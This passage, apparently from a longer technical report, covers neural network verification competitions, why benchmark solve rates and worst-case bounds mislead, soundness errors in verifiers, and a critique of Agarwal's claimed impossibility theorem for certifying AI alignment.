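The average question took about 5 seconds on Conv Small and more than 6 minutes on Marabou. The shares of questions solved on these benchmarks do not show how often verification succeeds in general, because researchers choose benchmarks to be challenging. For example, for two image benchmarks in the competition, the designers removed questions that a quick bound could settle.

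Worst-case running-time bounds don't predict when a practical verifier will succeed or fail. They guarantee that some networks of a given size are hard, but a verifier can settle a question about another network of the same size with a single good bound on its output. A timeout doesn't show that a question is inherently hard either, since another method might settle it immediately. Information about the individual question is more useful. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained a program to predict timeouts from features such as the number of unstable neurons and the progress of the search. Stopping the runs that it predicted would time out reduced the total running time by 64% on average, with a similar number of questions solved.

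The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, much like those in the standard reduction. Their purpose was to test verifiers for errors, because the correct answers were known in advance. Success on them would not contradict the lower bounds, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and random formulas are not necessarily among the hardest of their size.

Practical verifiers are also less exact than the theory assumes. The organisers found counterexamples that broke the specification on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They counted incorrect or unsupported answers twice, with and without a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. Most tools had at most 20 in either count. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not guarantee its proofs, had 55 in one count and 437 in the other. The organisers listed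 none for α,β-CROWN.

The next competition was due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), but no report of its results appears to be available yet.

### Does the hardness show that alignment cannot be verified?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the objectives its designers intended. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all of these properties:

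- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs
- tractability: it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

The proof assumes two of the three properties at a time and argues that the third must fail. Agarwal uses the hardness of network verification only in the case that assumes soundness and generality. A sound and general procedure would have to decide, for every ReLU network, whether a given linear inequality holds for all inputs, and Agarwal cites Katz and colleagues for the hardness of this problem. For transformers, the networks behind language models, Agarwal makes the stronger claim that the problem is undecidable. This claim relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

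For ReLU networks, this step is essentially correct if P ≠ NP. Agarwal also cites the large number of linear regions, which is not evidence of hardness on its own, but the step doesn't need it because the NP-hardness of positivity already covers unrestricted inputs. The theorem is only that the three properties cannot occur together, so this step is enough to prove it for linear specifications.

The other two steps add little support. To show that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be general, Agarwal assumes that two networks can compute the same function yet differ in alignment. But the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on the function a network computes, so no definition of alignment can meet both conditions. This step doesn't use the limit on running time either, so if it were valid, no procedure could be both sound and general, however long it ran. But Agarwal says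 elsewhere that exhaustive search is both.

Agarwal argues that a verifier cannot be sound if it is both general and tractable. The argument assumes that a polynomial-time verifier can only test a network on finitely many inputs, but a verifier can also read the weights. For an input-convex network, for example, one linear program can prove that the output stays above a threshold on an infinite set of inputs.

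Exact verification of ReLU networks is coNP-hard even on an arbitrarily small ball, so limiting the inputs to a bounded set is not enough to make sound verification tractable, contrary to Agarwal's suggestion. Agarwal's argument avoids this problem only by fixing the network's size, which makes polynomial growth meaningless. A verifier can be both sound and fast if it may answer "unknown", but then it can no longer be required to certify every aligned system.

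The hardness of verification shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure gives the correct verdict for every ReLU network. A developer needs a certificate for only one system and may be able to design it so that a proof is easy to find. The undecidability result is also limited, because it requires unbounded precision or computation. A language model with finite precision and a fixed limit on text length has finitely many inputs, so exhaustive testing could in principle verify a precise rule about its outputs, though there are far too many inputs to try. Both results also require a precise specification of alignment, which Agarwal argues does not exist.
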